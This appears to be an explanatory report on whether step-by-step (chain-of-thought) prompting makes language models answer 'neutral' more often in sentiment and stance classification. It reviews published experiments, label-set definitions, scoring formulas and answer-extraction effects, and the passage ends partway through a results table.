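# When "Let's think step by step" makes language models answer "neutral": chain-of-thought prompting in sentiment and stance classification

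## What is a step-by-step instruction, and what counts as a neutral answer?

Text classification means giving a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Sentiment classification might label a film review positive or negative, and stance classification might label a tweet for or against a policy. A model can be trained to do this on many labeled examples. A large language model, which estimates how likely each possible continuation of a text is, can often do it without that training. Someone describes the task, adds the text, and reads what the model writes next. Chain-of-thought prompting means asking the model to write out reasoning before it answers. This helps a great deal with arithmetic, but in sentiment and stance classification it sometimes makes models answer "neutral" or "unclear" more often and score lower.

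### Prompts with and without solved examples

In *Is ChatGPT a General-Purpose Natural Language Processing Task Solver?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used a typical classification prompt. They asked for the sentiment of each snippet of text and added, "The answer should be exact 'positive' or 'negative'." They then gave a line from a film review, "it 's a stunning lyrical work of considerable force and truth", for which the correct answer is "positive". This prompt is zero-shot because it contains an instruction but no solved examples, and direct because it calls for the label alone.

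A few-shot prompt puts some solved examples in front of the new text. The term comes from the paper that introduced GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), where it meant as many examples as would fit in the model's input, typically 10 to 100. The examples change only the text that the model continues, not the model's weights.

In this setup, the model can still give answers that are not on the list. Qin and colleagues report that ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 sometimes wrote "neutral" or "mixed" despite the prompt's explicit wording. Some of these answers therefore occur even when the prompt doesn't ask for reasoning, so measuring the effect of reasoning requires a comparison with the direct prompt.

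### Chain-of-thought prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting began as a kind of few-shot prompting. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added worked reasoning to each solved example in ordinary few-shot prompts. In one example, a man has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The standard prompt gives only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought prompt first explains that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model was then asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6. It answered 27 when given the standard prompt, but with the chain-of-thought prompt it wrote out the subtraction and addition and got the correct answer, 9.

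The gains appeared only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters or more, and were very small or negative on single-step problems. Wei and colleagues also found that when models wrote the reasoning after the answer, or wrote a row of dots in its place, they did about as well as with no reasoning at all. This suggests that the content of the text before the answer matters, because the model produces its answer as a continuation of that text. That helps if the reasoning is heading toward the right answer and presumably hurts if it isn't.

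*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt was enough to get a model to reason without worked examples. A step-by-step instruction is a phrase like this added to a zero-shot prompt, and the rationale is the reasoning text that follows it. The paper's procedure calls the model twice.

1. The first call contains the question and the beginning of an answer, which consists of the phrase. The model continues from there and writes the rationale.
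2. The second call contains everything so far (question, phrase and rationale) plus a new half-sentence that asks for the answer in a particular format. For multiple-choice questions this is "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is". The model completes the sentence.

A simple program then takes the first piece of the completion that fits the format. If the model writes "probably 375 and 376", the program records 375. The whole process of turning free text into one answer is called answer extraction. For a film review, the second call might end with "Therefore, the sentiment (positive or negative) is", and the program would take whichever of those two words appeared first in the completion.

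"Let's think step by step" caught on because of its results in arithmetic. On MultiArith, a set of multi-step word problems, it raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 17.7% to 78.7%. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 phrases on the same problems, and this one gave the highest accuracy. "Let's think" reached 57.5%, while "Abrakadabra!" reached 15.5%, slightly below the accuracy with no phrase. The phrase was an obvious thing to try on other tasks because it had more than quadrupled accuracy and could be reused unchanged, without examples.

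But their twelve datasets covered arithmetic, commonsense, symbolic and other logical problems. None was a sentiment or stance task. The nearest relatives are probably the commonsense questions, where the method gave no overall gain: on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice set, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. Reading through the errors there, Kojima and colleagues found that the model often named several options when it had trouble narrowing them down. Asked what getting in shape requires, it reasoned about exercise, diet and sleep and concluded "B, C, and D". The correct answer was B, which the model had given under the direct prompt. (A program that takes the first capital letter would still record B, so the score can hide this sort of hedging.)

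The choice of extraction phrase can also affect measured accuracy more than the step-by-step instruction does. StrategyQA consists of yes/no questions that require unstated intermediate steps. With an extraction phrase fitted to the yes/no format, the instruction seemed to raise accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. With the plain phrase "The answer is", accuracy fell from 54.3% to 52.3%. The model and questions were the same, and nearly all of the difference between these results comes from how answers to the direct prompt were extracted.

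### Sentiment and stance

A text's sentiment is its emotional polarity, which can be positive, negative or neutral. Stance is the author's position on a particular target, such as a politician or a proposal. Stance requires a named target, whereas a text such as "I am happy" can have a sentiment without being about anything in particular.

A text's sentiment can be the opposite of its stance. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (AlDayel and Magdy, 2020) gives the example "I am sad that Hillary lost this presidential race", a tweet with negative sentiment and a favorable stance toward Hillary Clinton. In the collection of about 4,000 tweets that the paper examines, only about 35% of the tweets in favor of their target had positive sentiment.

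Identifying stance often takes some inference, too. *Tutorials on Stance Detection using Pre-trained Language Models* (Chuang, 2023) discusses a tweet saying that a pregnancy, planned or not, brings families closer together. The tweet never mentions abortion, yet a reader can infer that the person who wrote it probably opposes legal abortion. Reasoning seems like it should help with this kind of multi-step problem.

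### The label sets

A label set is the list of answers a task allows. The gold label is the human label used to judge whether the model's answer is right. Three label sets matter most here.

The two-label and five-label sets share a source. In *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) collected 11,855 sentences from film reviews and had three people rate each sentence, and each phrase within it, on a 25-position slider that started at neutral. Most raters used only five regions of the slider, so the researchers reduced the scale to five classes, from very negative through neutral to very positive, in the version known as SST-5. For the two-label version, they dropped the neutral sentences, about 20% of the data, and merged the rest into positive and negative. The benchmark collection *GLUE* (2018) adopted this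 version under the name SST-2.

The standard three labels for stance come from a 2016 research competition, *SemEval-2016 Task 6*. Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2016) labeled 4,870 English tweets as favor, against or neither toward six targets, including atheism, Hillary Clinton and the legalization of abortion. The labels are unevenly distributed. In the main test set, which covers five of the targets, 24.3% of tweets are in favor, 57.3% are against and 18.4% are neither. For the sixth target, Donald Trump, 36.8% are neither.

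### Four things that "neutral" can mean

Someone who calls a text neutral might mean that it expresses no opinion, that it expresses a mixed opinion, that its author has an opinion the reader can't determine, or that it has nothing to do with the target. Datasets differ in which of these cases they label neutral, so the label's name alone doesn't reliably show which ones it covers.

In SemEval's stance data, "neither" nearly always means that the tweet doesn't reveal a stance. Annotators had separate options for a tweeter who is neutral toward the target and for a tweet that gives no clue, but they chose the first for fewer than 1% of tweets, so the organizers merged the two. (Their example of real neutrality, "Hillary Clinton has some strengths and some weaknesses", is arguably a mixed opinion.) Mohammad and colleagues state that their task "does not include an explicit neutral class". A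 model that answers "neutral" because it finds points on both sides is therefore using a category that hardly exists in this dataset.

*Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) gives the sentiment label "neither" to tweets on the five main targets that mix positive and negative language, and also to those that contain no positive or negative language.

The middle class in SST-5 is an unintended mixture of different kinds of sentences. For *DynaSent* (2020), another sentiment dataset, five people relabeled each sentence in one part of the treebank, with "mixed" as an option. The old and new labels agreed well for positive and negative sentences, but many of the old neutrals were relabeled as mixed or had no majority label.

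Some datasets distinguish the meanings. *NaijaSenti* (2022), a collection of Nigerian tweets, has separate labels for neutral, mixed and indeterminate. The table shows the label each kind of text would typically receive.

| Dataset | No opinion | Mixed opinion | Not determinable | Unrelated to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | removed | removed | removed | no target |
| SST-5 | neutral | neutral | neutral | no target |
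| SemEval-2016, stance | neither | neither | neither | neither |
| SemEval-2016, sentiment | neither | neither | no label | no target |
| *NaijaSenti* | neutral | mixed | indeterminate | no target |

Other stance datasets rely heavily on the fourth meaning. For *Zero-Shot Stance Detection* (2020), annotators produced only 350 neutral examples, so the researchers made more by pairing comments with unrelated topics. *Zero-shot Tweet-Level Stance Detection Enhanced by External Knowledge* (2026) uses "neutral" for texts that criticize or endorse both sides and a separate label, "irrelevant", for texts such as a defense of tariffs paired with the target "Support Ukraine's victory".

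People find these distinctions hard as well. *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* (2023) examines two datasets for a related task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). In both datasets, "neutral" was the most common label among items that annotators disagreed on and the least common among those with perfect agreement. The paper argues that the same label should not cover both having no strong reason for either side and having strong reasons for both.

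In this report, a neutral answer is any answer that takes neither side, whether the model writes "neutral", "mixed", "unclear" or "none", and whether or not the label set allows it. A committed answer takes a side. In a two-label task like SST-2, every gold label is positive or negative, so a neutral answer is always wrong, even when "mixed" is a fair description of the review.

### How the scores work

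A confusion matrix shows how often the model gave each answer for each gold label. Here is an invented example for 100 tweets, with a label distribution close to that of the SemEval test set.

| Gold label | Answered favor | Answered against | Answered neither | Total | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favor | 15 | 4 | 6 | 25 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Against | 5 | 40 | 10 | 55 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
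| Neither | 5 | 6 | 9 | 20 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct: (15 + 40 + 9) / 100 = 0.64. The other scores look at one label at a time. Precision is the share of the model's answers with label $c$ that are right. Recall is the share of the texts with gold label $c$ that the model finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either one is low:

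$$P_c = \frac{\text{correct answers } c}{\text{all answers } c}, \qquad R_c = \frac{\text{correct answers } c}{\text{all texts with gold label } c}, \qquad F1_c = \frac{2 P_c R_c}{P_c + R_c}$$

For "against", the model gave that answer 50 times and was right 40 times, so precision is 0.80. There were 55 such tweets to find, so recall is 40/55, or 0.73. Macro-F1 is the plain average over all $C$ labels:

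$$\text{macro-}F1 = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} F1_c$$

In the example, macro-F1 is (0.60 + 0.76 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.59. It is lower than the accuracy because the 20 "neither" tweets, which the model handles badly, count as much as the 55 "against" tweets. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) notes that macro-F1 makes poor performance on a rare label easier to see, but that one still needs the results for each label to find where the errors are.

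Two differences in scoring complicate comparisons between studies. The official SemEval score averages F1 over "favor" and "against" only, which gives 0.68 for the matrix above. Wrong "neither" answers still lower this score because they reduce recall on the other two labels, but correct ones do not directly raise it. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) describes a second formula, also called macro F1, that averages precision and recall over the labels and then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. The two macro F1 formulas agree to within 0.01 on this matrix, but they can differ by as much as 0.5 in extreme cases, and they can rank the same classifiers in a different order.

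## Does the instruction make models answer "neutral" more often?

Step-by-step prompting made the model answer "neutral" more often in the most direct test available. For a tutorial on stance detection, Chuang gave one model the same tweets with a direct prompt, a few-shot prompt and a step-by-step instruction, then compared the confusion matrices. The other evidence is weaker. One large experiment found the same shift, but its prompts asked for an explanation after the label. Most newer stance studies report scores without counting neutral answers, and a study of financial news found a shift away from "neutral".

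### Abortion tweets with three labels

Chuang tested gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT in early 2023, on the SemEval-2016 tweets about the legalization of abortion. The test set has 279 tweets: 188 against, 46 in favor and 45 neither. The prompts call the third label "neutral-or-unclear" and define all three labels in the terms given to SemEval's annotators. Of the three prompts, the one with the step-by-step instruction scored lowest.

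| Prompt | Macro-F1 | F1, against | F1, favor | F1, neutral | Neutral answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.507 | 0.414 | 0.672 | 0.436 | 157 (56%) | 133 |
| Few-shot | 0.637 | 0.671 | 0.677 | 0.563 | 97 (35%) | 180 |
| Step-by-step | 0.388 | 0.235 | 0.568 | 0.360 | 205 (73%) | 97 |

The tutorial prints the F1 scores, and the last two columns follow from them. The F1 formula from the previous section can also take this form:

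$$F1_c = \frac{2 \times \text{correct answers } c}{\text{all answers } c + \text{all texts with gold label } c}$$

Under the step-by-step instruction, 205 "neutral" answers, 45 of them correct, give the printed score for that label, because 2 × 45 / (205 + 45) = 0.360. The answers for the three labels then add up to 279, as they should.

The share of neutral answers rose from 56% to 73%, while 16% of the gold labels in the set are neutral. Chuang describes this as "a strong tendency to predict the NONE stance" and suggests that the model tends to conclude that the stance is unclear after reasoning step by step.

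The same arithmetic recovers every cell of the two confusion matrices. Each cell in the table below gives the number for the direct prompt first, then the number for the step-by-step prompt.

| Gold label | Tweets | Answered favor | Answered against | Answered neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favor | 46 | 40 → 27 | 0 → 0 | 6 → 19 |
| Against | 188 | 32 → 22 | 49 → 25 | 107 → 141 |
| Neither | 45 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 44 → 45 |

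The step-by-step prompt added a net 48 neutral answers. Only one of these was for a tweet whose gold label is neutral, which is why the shift hurt performance so much.

Chance is an unlikely explanation. Even if the two sets of answers came from separate samples of tweets, a difference of 17 percentage points would be about four standard errors. Neutral answers also rose from 63 to 89 on the 120 tweets that Chuang set aside for choosing between prompts, although only 32 of those tweets had neutral gold labels. Macro-F1 on this set fell from 0.631 to 0.450.

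The instruction accounts for only part of the surplus of neutral answers. With the direct prompt, the model already gave 112 more neutral answers than there were neutral tweets in the test set, and the step-by-step prompt raised that surplus to 160. Three solved examples, one for each label, reduced it to 52.

### Differences between the two prompts

It would be convenient if the step-by-step prompt were the direct prompt plus one sentence. It isn't quite.

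| Part of the prompt | Direct | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Asks for the tweet's stance on "Legalization of Abortion" | Same |
| Definitions | "in-favor" if one can infer support, "against" if one can infer opposition, "neutral-or-unclear" if the tweeter is neutral or the tweet gives no clue | Same |
| Before the tweet | "Please use exactly one word from the following 3 categories", then the labels | Nothing |
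| After the tweet | "The stance of the tweet is:" | The opening question again, a request to finish with one of the three labels, the labels, then "Let's think step by step." |

The format request had to change, because a model can't reason in a prompt that allows it a single word. But the changes also moved the list of labels from before the tweet to after it, which makes "neutral-or-unclear" the last label before the rationale. They also removed the half-sentence that the model would otherwise complete with a label. None of Chuang's three prompts uses the new layout without the phrase "Let's think step by step". The test therefore shows the effect of changing the whole prompt, and the phrase may account for all of the shift or only some of it.

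It is also unclear whether answer extraction added to the neutral count. The direct prompt yields a word, and the step-by-step prompt yields a short paragraph with a label at the end, so the tutorial's code handles the two in separate modes. The label looks easy to extract in the sample response that the tutorial prints. The model explains that a tweet telling the religious right to stay out of the writer's uterus implies support for legal abortion, and it ends with "in-favor". All 279 step-by-step responses received one of the three labels, so either the model named a label every time or the program filled one in when it found none. If the program filled in "neutral", some of the 48 extra neutral answers would be an artifact of extraction.

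The test also covers just one topic and one model. The tutorial includes a second model, FLAN-T5, but Chuang did not use the step-by-step prompt with it because its largest version has 11 billion parameters, far fewer than chain-of-thought prompting seems to need.

### Explanations after the label

A much larger experiment found a bigger shift in the same model, though with a different request. Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, varied four features of a prompt:

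- whether it defined the labels
- whether it asked for a label or for a numerical score for each label
- whether it asked for an explanation
- whether it used a long or a short wording

The combinations make 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 prompts per task. The researchers ran them on ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo again), Google's PaLM2 and a small open model, Falcon7b. Across four tasks, this produced 362,928 labels.

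One task was SST-5, the film-review sentences with five sentiment labels. It needed only eight prompts, because the dataset came without definitions to include. The table shows how ChatGPT distributed its labels over the 2,210 test sentences, averaged over the prompts with and without a request for an explanation.

| Label | Gold labels | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 18.1% | 5.05% | 1.43% |
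| Somewhat positive | 23.1% | 33.25% | 16.74% |
| Neutral | 17.6% | 19.68% | 54.37% |
| Somewhat negative | 28.6% | 26.12% | 19.57% |
| Very negative | 12.6% | 15.90% | 7.89% |

ChatGPT used the neutral label about as often as the human raters did without the instruction. When the instruction was added, neutral answers nearly tripled, all four non-neutral labels became rarer, and accuracy fell from 46.11% to 36.21%.

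The explanation prompts for sentiment differ from chain-of-thought prompting because they ask for the label first. The long versions include the instruction "Provide your response in the first line" and put the explanation in the second. One of the two short versions also specifies this order, and the other mentions the explanation last. ChatGPT therefore normally wrote its label before any reasons, so the text of the explanation can't have led it to "neutral". Asking for an explanation was apparently enough to make it choose that label more often.

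Half of the eight sentiment prompts behind these averages asked for numerical scores, and ChatGPT was much less accurate with those (35.91%) than with plain labels (46.39%). The shift toward neutral could also be larger in one half than in the other. The score prompts are unlikely to account for the whole shift, because they would have had to reach about 89% neutral to produce the average of 54% if the label prompts had stayed at 20%. But a smaller imbalance is quite possible. Atreja and colleagues note that they analyzed one feature at a time and that the features may interact.

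The other two models responded differently. The next table gives accuracy on SST-5 and on a stance task about rumors.

| Model | SST-5, no explanation | SST-5, explanation | Rumor stance, no explanation | Rumor stance, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 46.11% | 36.21% | 59.62% | 63.72% |
| PaLM2 | 50.33% | 55.70% | 62.55% | 60.04% |
| Falcon7b | 22.96% | 34.11% | 7.37% | 7.28% |

Asking for an explanation made PaLM2 and Falcon7b more accurate on sentiment, though it made ChatGPT less accurate. The gains are hard to interpret because the scores count only answers in the required format. PaLM2 often wrote a plain "negative" where the task required "somewhat negative" or "very negative". It did this less often when asked for an explanation, which raised its share of usable answers from 78% to 92%, so its accuracy with and without the request was measured on somewhat different sentences.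 At least 98% of ChatGPT's answers were usable either way, so this problem can't explain its shift.

The rumor task helps show why a move toward neutral doesn't always lower the score. The model reads two tweets and decides whether the second supports, denies, questions or comments on the first. "Comment" is the noncommittal option, for replies that make their own claim without clearly helping to settle whether the rumor is true. It is the gold label for 1,405 of the 1,675 pairs, or 84%. ChatGPT gained about four points when the prompt asked for an explanation. The request may have pushed it toward "comment", which could explain the gain, but this is a guess because Atreja and colleagues publish label shares for only two combinations of model and task.

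In the second of those combinations, Falcon7b judged whether social media comments were toxic. Asking for an explanation raised the share it called toxic from 78% to 92%, although the true share is 17%. Such a request can therefore change the label distribution a great deal, but it doesn't always make a model more cautious. The direction of the change depends on the model and the task.

### Newer models

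Both increases in neutral answers come from gpt-3.5-turbo. Nobody seems to have repeated Chuang's comparison on a model from 2025 or 2026 and counted the neutral answers, though some recent studies come close.

*Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media* (Beck, Yazdani and colleagues, 2026) replicated the loss of accuracy. It tested four open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters on four collections of tweets. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered macro-F1 for all four models on three of the collections. The figures below are for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, with macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

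| Tweets about | Gold labels that take no side | Direct | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six targets from SemEval-2016 | 26% | 62.45 | 53.51 |
| Covid-19 debates in the US | 34% | 65.10 | 55.32 |
| Company mergers | 77% | 60.29 | 58.84 |
| Covid-19 measures in Germany | 80% | 45.23 | 45.32 |

The model lost about nine points on the two collections in which most tweets take a side, and little or nothing on the two in which most tweets don't. This pattern is suggestive because a shift toward neutral answers could produce it, but a score can fall for many reasons. Four collections are too few to settle the question, especially as they also differ in language and subject. Macro-F1 also gives the rare labels that take a side as much weight as the common neutral one.

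The same study reports the direction of the shift for a related method, in which each model reviewed its first label and revised it if it seemed inadequate. On the German tweets, this raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 45.23 to 51.58. Beck and colleagues attributed the gain to a tendency to change labels to neutral, which is usually the right answer in that collection. The method differs from a step-by-step instruction, but both make the model do more work before its final label.

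More text before the label doesn't always push models toward neutral, though. When Beck and colleagues added other tweets by the same person to the prompt, some correct answers became wrong. Most of these new errors were "favor" or "against", including more than 90% of those in the American Covid-19 collection.

The clearest evidence against a general shift toward neutral comes from finance. In *Reasoning or Overthinking*, Vamvourellis and Mehta (2025) had three OpenAI models label 4,845 financial news sentences as positive, negative or neutral. One prompt asked for the label alone, and another asked for a brief chain of reasoning first. This is close to the comparison needed to answer the question, with newer models and published confusion matrices.

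| Model | Neutral answers, direct | Neutral answers, brief reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.8% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.7% | 33.0% |
| o3-mini | 30.6% | 28.8% |

Neutral makes up 59.3% of the gold labels. All three models answered "neutral" too rarely with the direct prompt, and even less often when asked to reason. GPT-4.1 changed the most, mainly toward "positive", which rose from 38.7% of its answers to 47.4%. o3-mini reasons internally whatever the prompt says, so its two columns don't really compare reasoning with no reasoning. Still, it gave the fewest neutral answers, which is striking.

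GPT-4o gave slightly more neutral answers to sentences that the annotators had labeled positive or negative (up from 5.9% to 6.8% of the whole dataset) and fewer to sentences labeled neutral. Its total combines these opposite changes, so the full matrix is needed to see them.

The meaning of the labels probably matters here. The annotators in this dataset rated sentences by the short-term effect they expected on a company's share price, and a model that reasons about a business can often find such an effect. For example, o3-mini once inferred from a company's presence in a few American towns that its business was growing, and labeled the sentence positive. But models with longer rationales sometimes labeled sentences about small sales increases neutral because a 1% rise might not mean much, while annotators generally labeled them positive.

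Reasoning may exaggerate a model's existing tendency to overuse or underuse "neutral", which would fit both this study and Chuang's. On the abortion tweets, the direct prompt produced too many neutral answers, and the step-by-step prompt produced even more. On the financial sentences, the direct prompt produced too few, and reasoning reduced the number further. ChatGPT's results on SST-5 fit less well, because its neutral share was about right before the request for an explanation nearly tripled it. There are too few studies to treat this as more than a hypothesis.

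The newest models still have much of their difficulty in separating neutral answers from committed ones. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 with Jev, a model built for decision tasks. The two general-purpose models confuse "favor" with "against" far less often than Jev does, but they are much closer to it in the number of errors that involve the neutral label. A step-by-step instruction could still affect these errors, but the comparison doesn't show whether it would or in which direction.

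### Tasks with only two labels

In every test that showed more neutral answers, the model could choose a noncommittal label. The claim is more surprising for a two-label task, where the model could avoid taking a side only by answering with something other than the two labels.

Models do sometimes answer "neutral" when the only labels are positive and negative, as Qin and colleagues found with ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 (here text-davinci-003) on SST-2. They don't report how many answers were neutral, but ChatGPT got 93.7% of the 872 test sentences right and GPT-3.5 got 88.8%, so at most about 55 of ChatGPT's answers and 98 of GPT-3.5's can have been neutral. Some of those errors were presumably confusions of positive with negative. Qin and colleagues think the neutral answers partly explain why both models scored below FLAN, an earlier model that reached 94.6%.

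The study used "Let's think step by step" only on its reasoning datasets, so these neutral answers are a baseline. That baseline seems to vary by task. ChatGPT also gave answers such as "It is unclear" to yes/no questions about a passage, but when asked whether one sentence follows from another, both models gave only the two allowed answers.

A few results bear on what reasoning might add, and they don't all point the same way:

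- *ChatGPT Prompting Cannot Estimate Predictive Uncertainty in High-Resource Languages* (2023) describes a small trial of zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting. On five sentiment items that ChatGPT had previously got wrong, reasoning brought no overall improvement and seemed to make the model less confident in its answers. On commonsense questions its confidence rose instead. Lower confidence might go along with more neutral answers, but five items, all chosen because the model had failed on them, can't show much.
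- *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (2025) used a prompt that allows only "FAVOR" or "AGAINST". In preliminary experiments, zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting and a direct prompt gave similar outcomes, and the researchers chose the direct one because it was much faster. A large flood of neutral answers would probably have shown up as a difference, while a small increase might not have.
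- The toxicity task of Atreja and colleagues also has two labels. ChatGPT's answers were usable 99.91% of the time without an explanation and 99.71% with one. Whatever the request did to its sentiment labels, here it hardly ever led the model to leave the label set. But these prompts, too, asked for the explanation after the answer.

No published study seems to have added a step-by-step instruction to a two-label sentiment or stance task and counted the neutral answers. The claim that the instruction makes models answer "neutral" in such tasks is inferred from two separate findings. ChatGPT sometimes answers "neutral" when the prompt forbids it, and when the prompt allowed it, ChatGPT did so more often after a step-by-step instruction. The inference is reasonable, but the findings don't show how large the effect would be in a two-label task, because a label that the prompt offers three times,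 as in the abortion test, is much easier to choose than one that it rules out.

The size of the effect would also depend on how the label is obtained. In the two-call procedure of Kojima and colleagues, the second call can name the two allowed labels, so the model is unlikely to answer "mixed" even if it saw merit on both sides in its rationale. In a single call, the model writes its own conclusion and can answer "mixed".

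## How does a shift toward neutral lower the score?

In a two-label task, a model gets credit only for texts on which it takes a side. Let $n$ be the share of its answers that are neutral and $a$ the accuracy of its committed answers. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = (1 - n) \times a$$

A step-by-step instruction could raise $a$ and still lower the product. Here is an invented example with 1,000 film reviews.

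| Prompt | Neutral answers ($n$) | Accuracy of committed answers ($a$) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2% | 96% | 94.1% |
| Step-by-step | 12% | 98% | 86.2% |

With the step-by-step prompt, the model scores 7.8 points lower, although it is right more often when it answers "positive" or "negative". It answers "neutral" for 12% of the reviews, so it can't score above 88%, and its score would still have been lower if it had classified all the other reviews correctly.

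$a$ can rise even if the model reads reviews no better than before. Suppose 100 reviews move from a committed answer to "neutral" and all other answers stay the same. The number of correct answers falls by about 78, so the model had been right on about 78 of those 100 reviews. They were harder than average, so removing them raises the accuracy of the remaining committed answers.

Suppose the model has to relabel every review it called neutral, using only the two labels, and is right 70% of the time. The direct prompt's score rises to 95.5% and the step-by-step prompt's to 94.6%. The gap shrinks from 7.8 points to 0.8, so nearly all of the original gap came from the model answering "neutral" instead of choosing one of the two labels.

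A published accuracy figure usually doesn't separate neutral answers from other errors, and neither do separate figures for each label. In the SST-2 test by Qin and colleagues, ChatGPT got 96.7% of the negative reviews right but only 90.8% of the positive ones. Most of its errors were therefore on positive reviews, but we can't tell from these figures how many were neutral answers.

### When a neutral answer can help

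With three or more labels, "neutral" is sometimes correct. Consider one text that moves from a committed answer to a neutral one. Let $p$ be the chance that the committed answer was right, and $q$ the chance that the gold label is neutral. The move changes the expected number of correct answers by

$$q - p$$

In a two-label task $q$ is zero, so a move to neutral can never help. At best it replaces one wrong answer with another.

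Chuang's abortion tweets show what this looks like with three labels. Going by the two confusion matrices, the direct prompt had been right on 37 of the net 48 tweets that moved to neutral, and only one of the 48 had a neutral gold label. That makes $p$ about 0.77 and $q$ about 0.02, for an average loss of 0.75 correct answers per tweet. Multiplied by 48, this gives the 36 lost answers that took accuracy from 47.7% to 34.8%. (The calculation treats each net change as one tweet moving to neutral, which is the simplest reading of the matrices.)

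The rumor task of Atreja and colleagues is the opposite case, because most of its gold labels are the noncommittal "comment". For a pair picked at random, $q$ is 0.84, so $p$ is at most 0.16. A program that always answered "comment" would be 84% accurate, well above ChatGPT's 60% to 64%. The pairs whose answers shift to "comment" may not be typical, but on this dataset a model could easily gain accuracy by giving that answer more often.

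Macro-F1 rewards this less. The program that always answers "comment" would get an F1 of 0.91 on that label and zero on the other three, for a macro-F1 of 0.23. ChatGPT's macro-F1 was 0.37 when it wasn't asked for an explanation and 0.39 when it was. Too many neutral answers can even lower the F1 of the neutral label. On the abortion tweets, recall on that label barely changed under the step-by-step prompt, but precision fell from 28% to 22%.

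### A ceiling on accuracy

If a model gives more neutral answers than there are neutral gold labels, the surplus must be wrong. This caps accuracy at a level that depends only on the label distribution.

On SST-5, ChatGPT labeled 54.4% of the sentences neutral when the prompt asked for an explanation, but only 17.6% of the gold labels are neutral. At least 36.8% of its answers were therefore wrong, so it couldn't have scored above 63.2%. When the prompt didn't ask for an explanation, the surplus of neutral answers was only about 2% of the sentences, but ChatGPT also overused some other labels. Together, these surpluses limited its score to at most 84.5%.

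The actual accuracies were far below these limits. With the request, accuracy fell by about 10 points while neutral answers rose by almost 35. If texts moving to neutral account for the whole fall, each move reduced the number of correct answers by about 0.29 on average, much less than on the abortion tweets. This is probably because the model's committed answers are often wrong anyway when it has to separate "somewhat positive" from "very positive".

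Recent models can also make most of their errors between neutral and the other labels. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* includes a test on 2,584 items from Chinese conversations, with thinking turned off. GPT-5.6 made 655 errors, and 620 of them involved the neutral label, either as the gold label or as the model's answer. Claude Sonnet 5 made 710 errors, and 609 of them involved neutral. These counts combine wrong "neutral" answers with missed neutral items, so they don't show whether the models answered "neutral" too often or too rarely.

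### Errors in answer extraction

Some drops in score come from the program that extracts the answers. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested whether models depend on the reasoning they write. In one task, models sorted news stories into four topics. The first extraction program searched each response for the topic names in a fixed order, starting with "world", so a passing mention of the world in a long rationale could override the model's conclusion. When they changed the program to check the last three lines first, Claude's measured accuracy rose from 27% to 86%.

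A similar program for sentiment can label a response neutral when the model gave a different answer or none. Rusnachenko, Golubev and Loukachevitch (2024), in *Large Language Models in Targeted Sentiment Analysis for Russian*, searched each response for "neutral", then "positive", then "negative". Under that rule, "The attitude is negative rather than neutral" counts as neutral. They also counted a response with no label as neutral. One small model, Phi-2, repeated the prompt and often reached the length limit before giving a label. Most of the people and organizations in their news texts appear in neutral contexts, so this default would often have been right by chance.

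Cruickshank and Ng (2023), in *Prompting and Fine-Tuning Open-Sourced Large Language Models for Stance Classification*, recorded "neutral" whenever a response contained words for more than one stance, or for none. A rationale that weighs support against opposition will often contain words for both. Their chain-of-thought prompt avoided much of this problem by using a second call to request a one-word answer, and it tended to give more usable answers than most of their other prompts. Applying the same rule to a single response containing both rationale and label could create an apparent shift toward neutral, because the rule could record "neutral" even when the model chose another label.

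Extraction can also hide neutral answers. For SST-2, Basu and Chakraborty took the last sentiment keyword in the response. If a model concludes that a review is mixed, with positive and negative elements, a program that searches only for the two allowed labels records "negative" because that word comes last.

Long reasoning also makes it more likely that the model never gives an answer. In a stock-trading experiment, *Inside the Trading Loop* (2026), reasoning and response shared one length limit, and 118 of 119 replies reached it when thinking was on. The researchers recovered a label from the raw text if the model had already written one. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (2026), the model MiniMax M2.5 sometimes repeated the same paragraph of reasoning until it reached the limit, and it returned nothing in 27 of 1,500 calls.

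Researchers then have to decide how to treat unusable answers, which in a two-label task include "neutral", and their choice can reverse the result. The table shows the results of four options for the invented example, with differences calculated before rounding.

| Treatment of neutral answers | Direct | Step-by-step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 94.1% | 86.2% | −7.8 |
| Replace with a random label | 95.1% | 92.2% | −2.8 |
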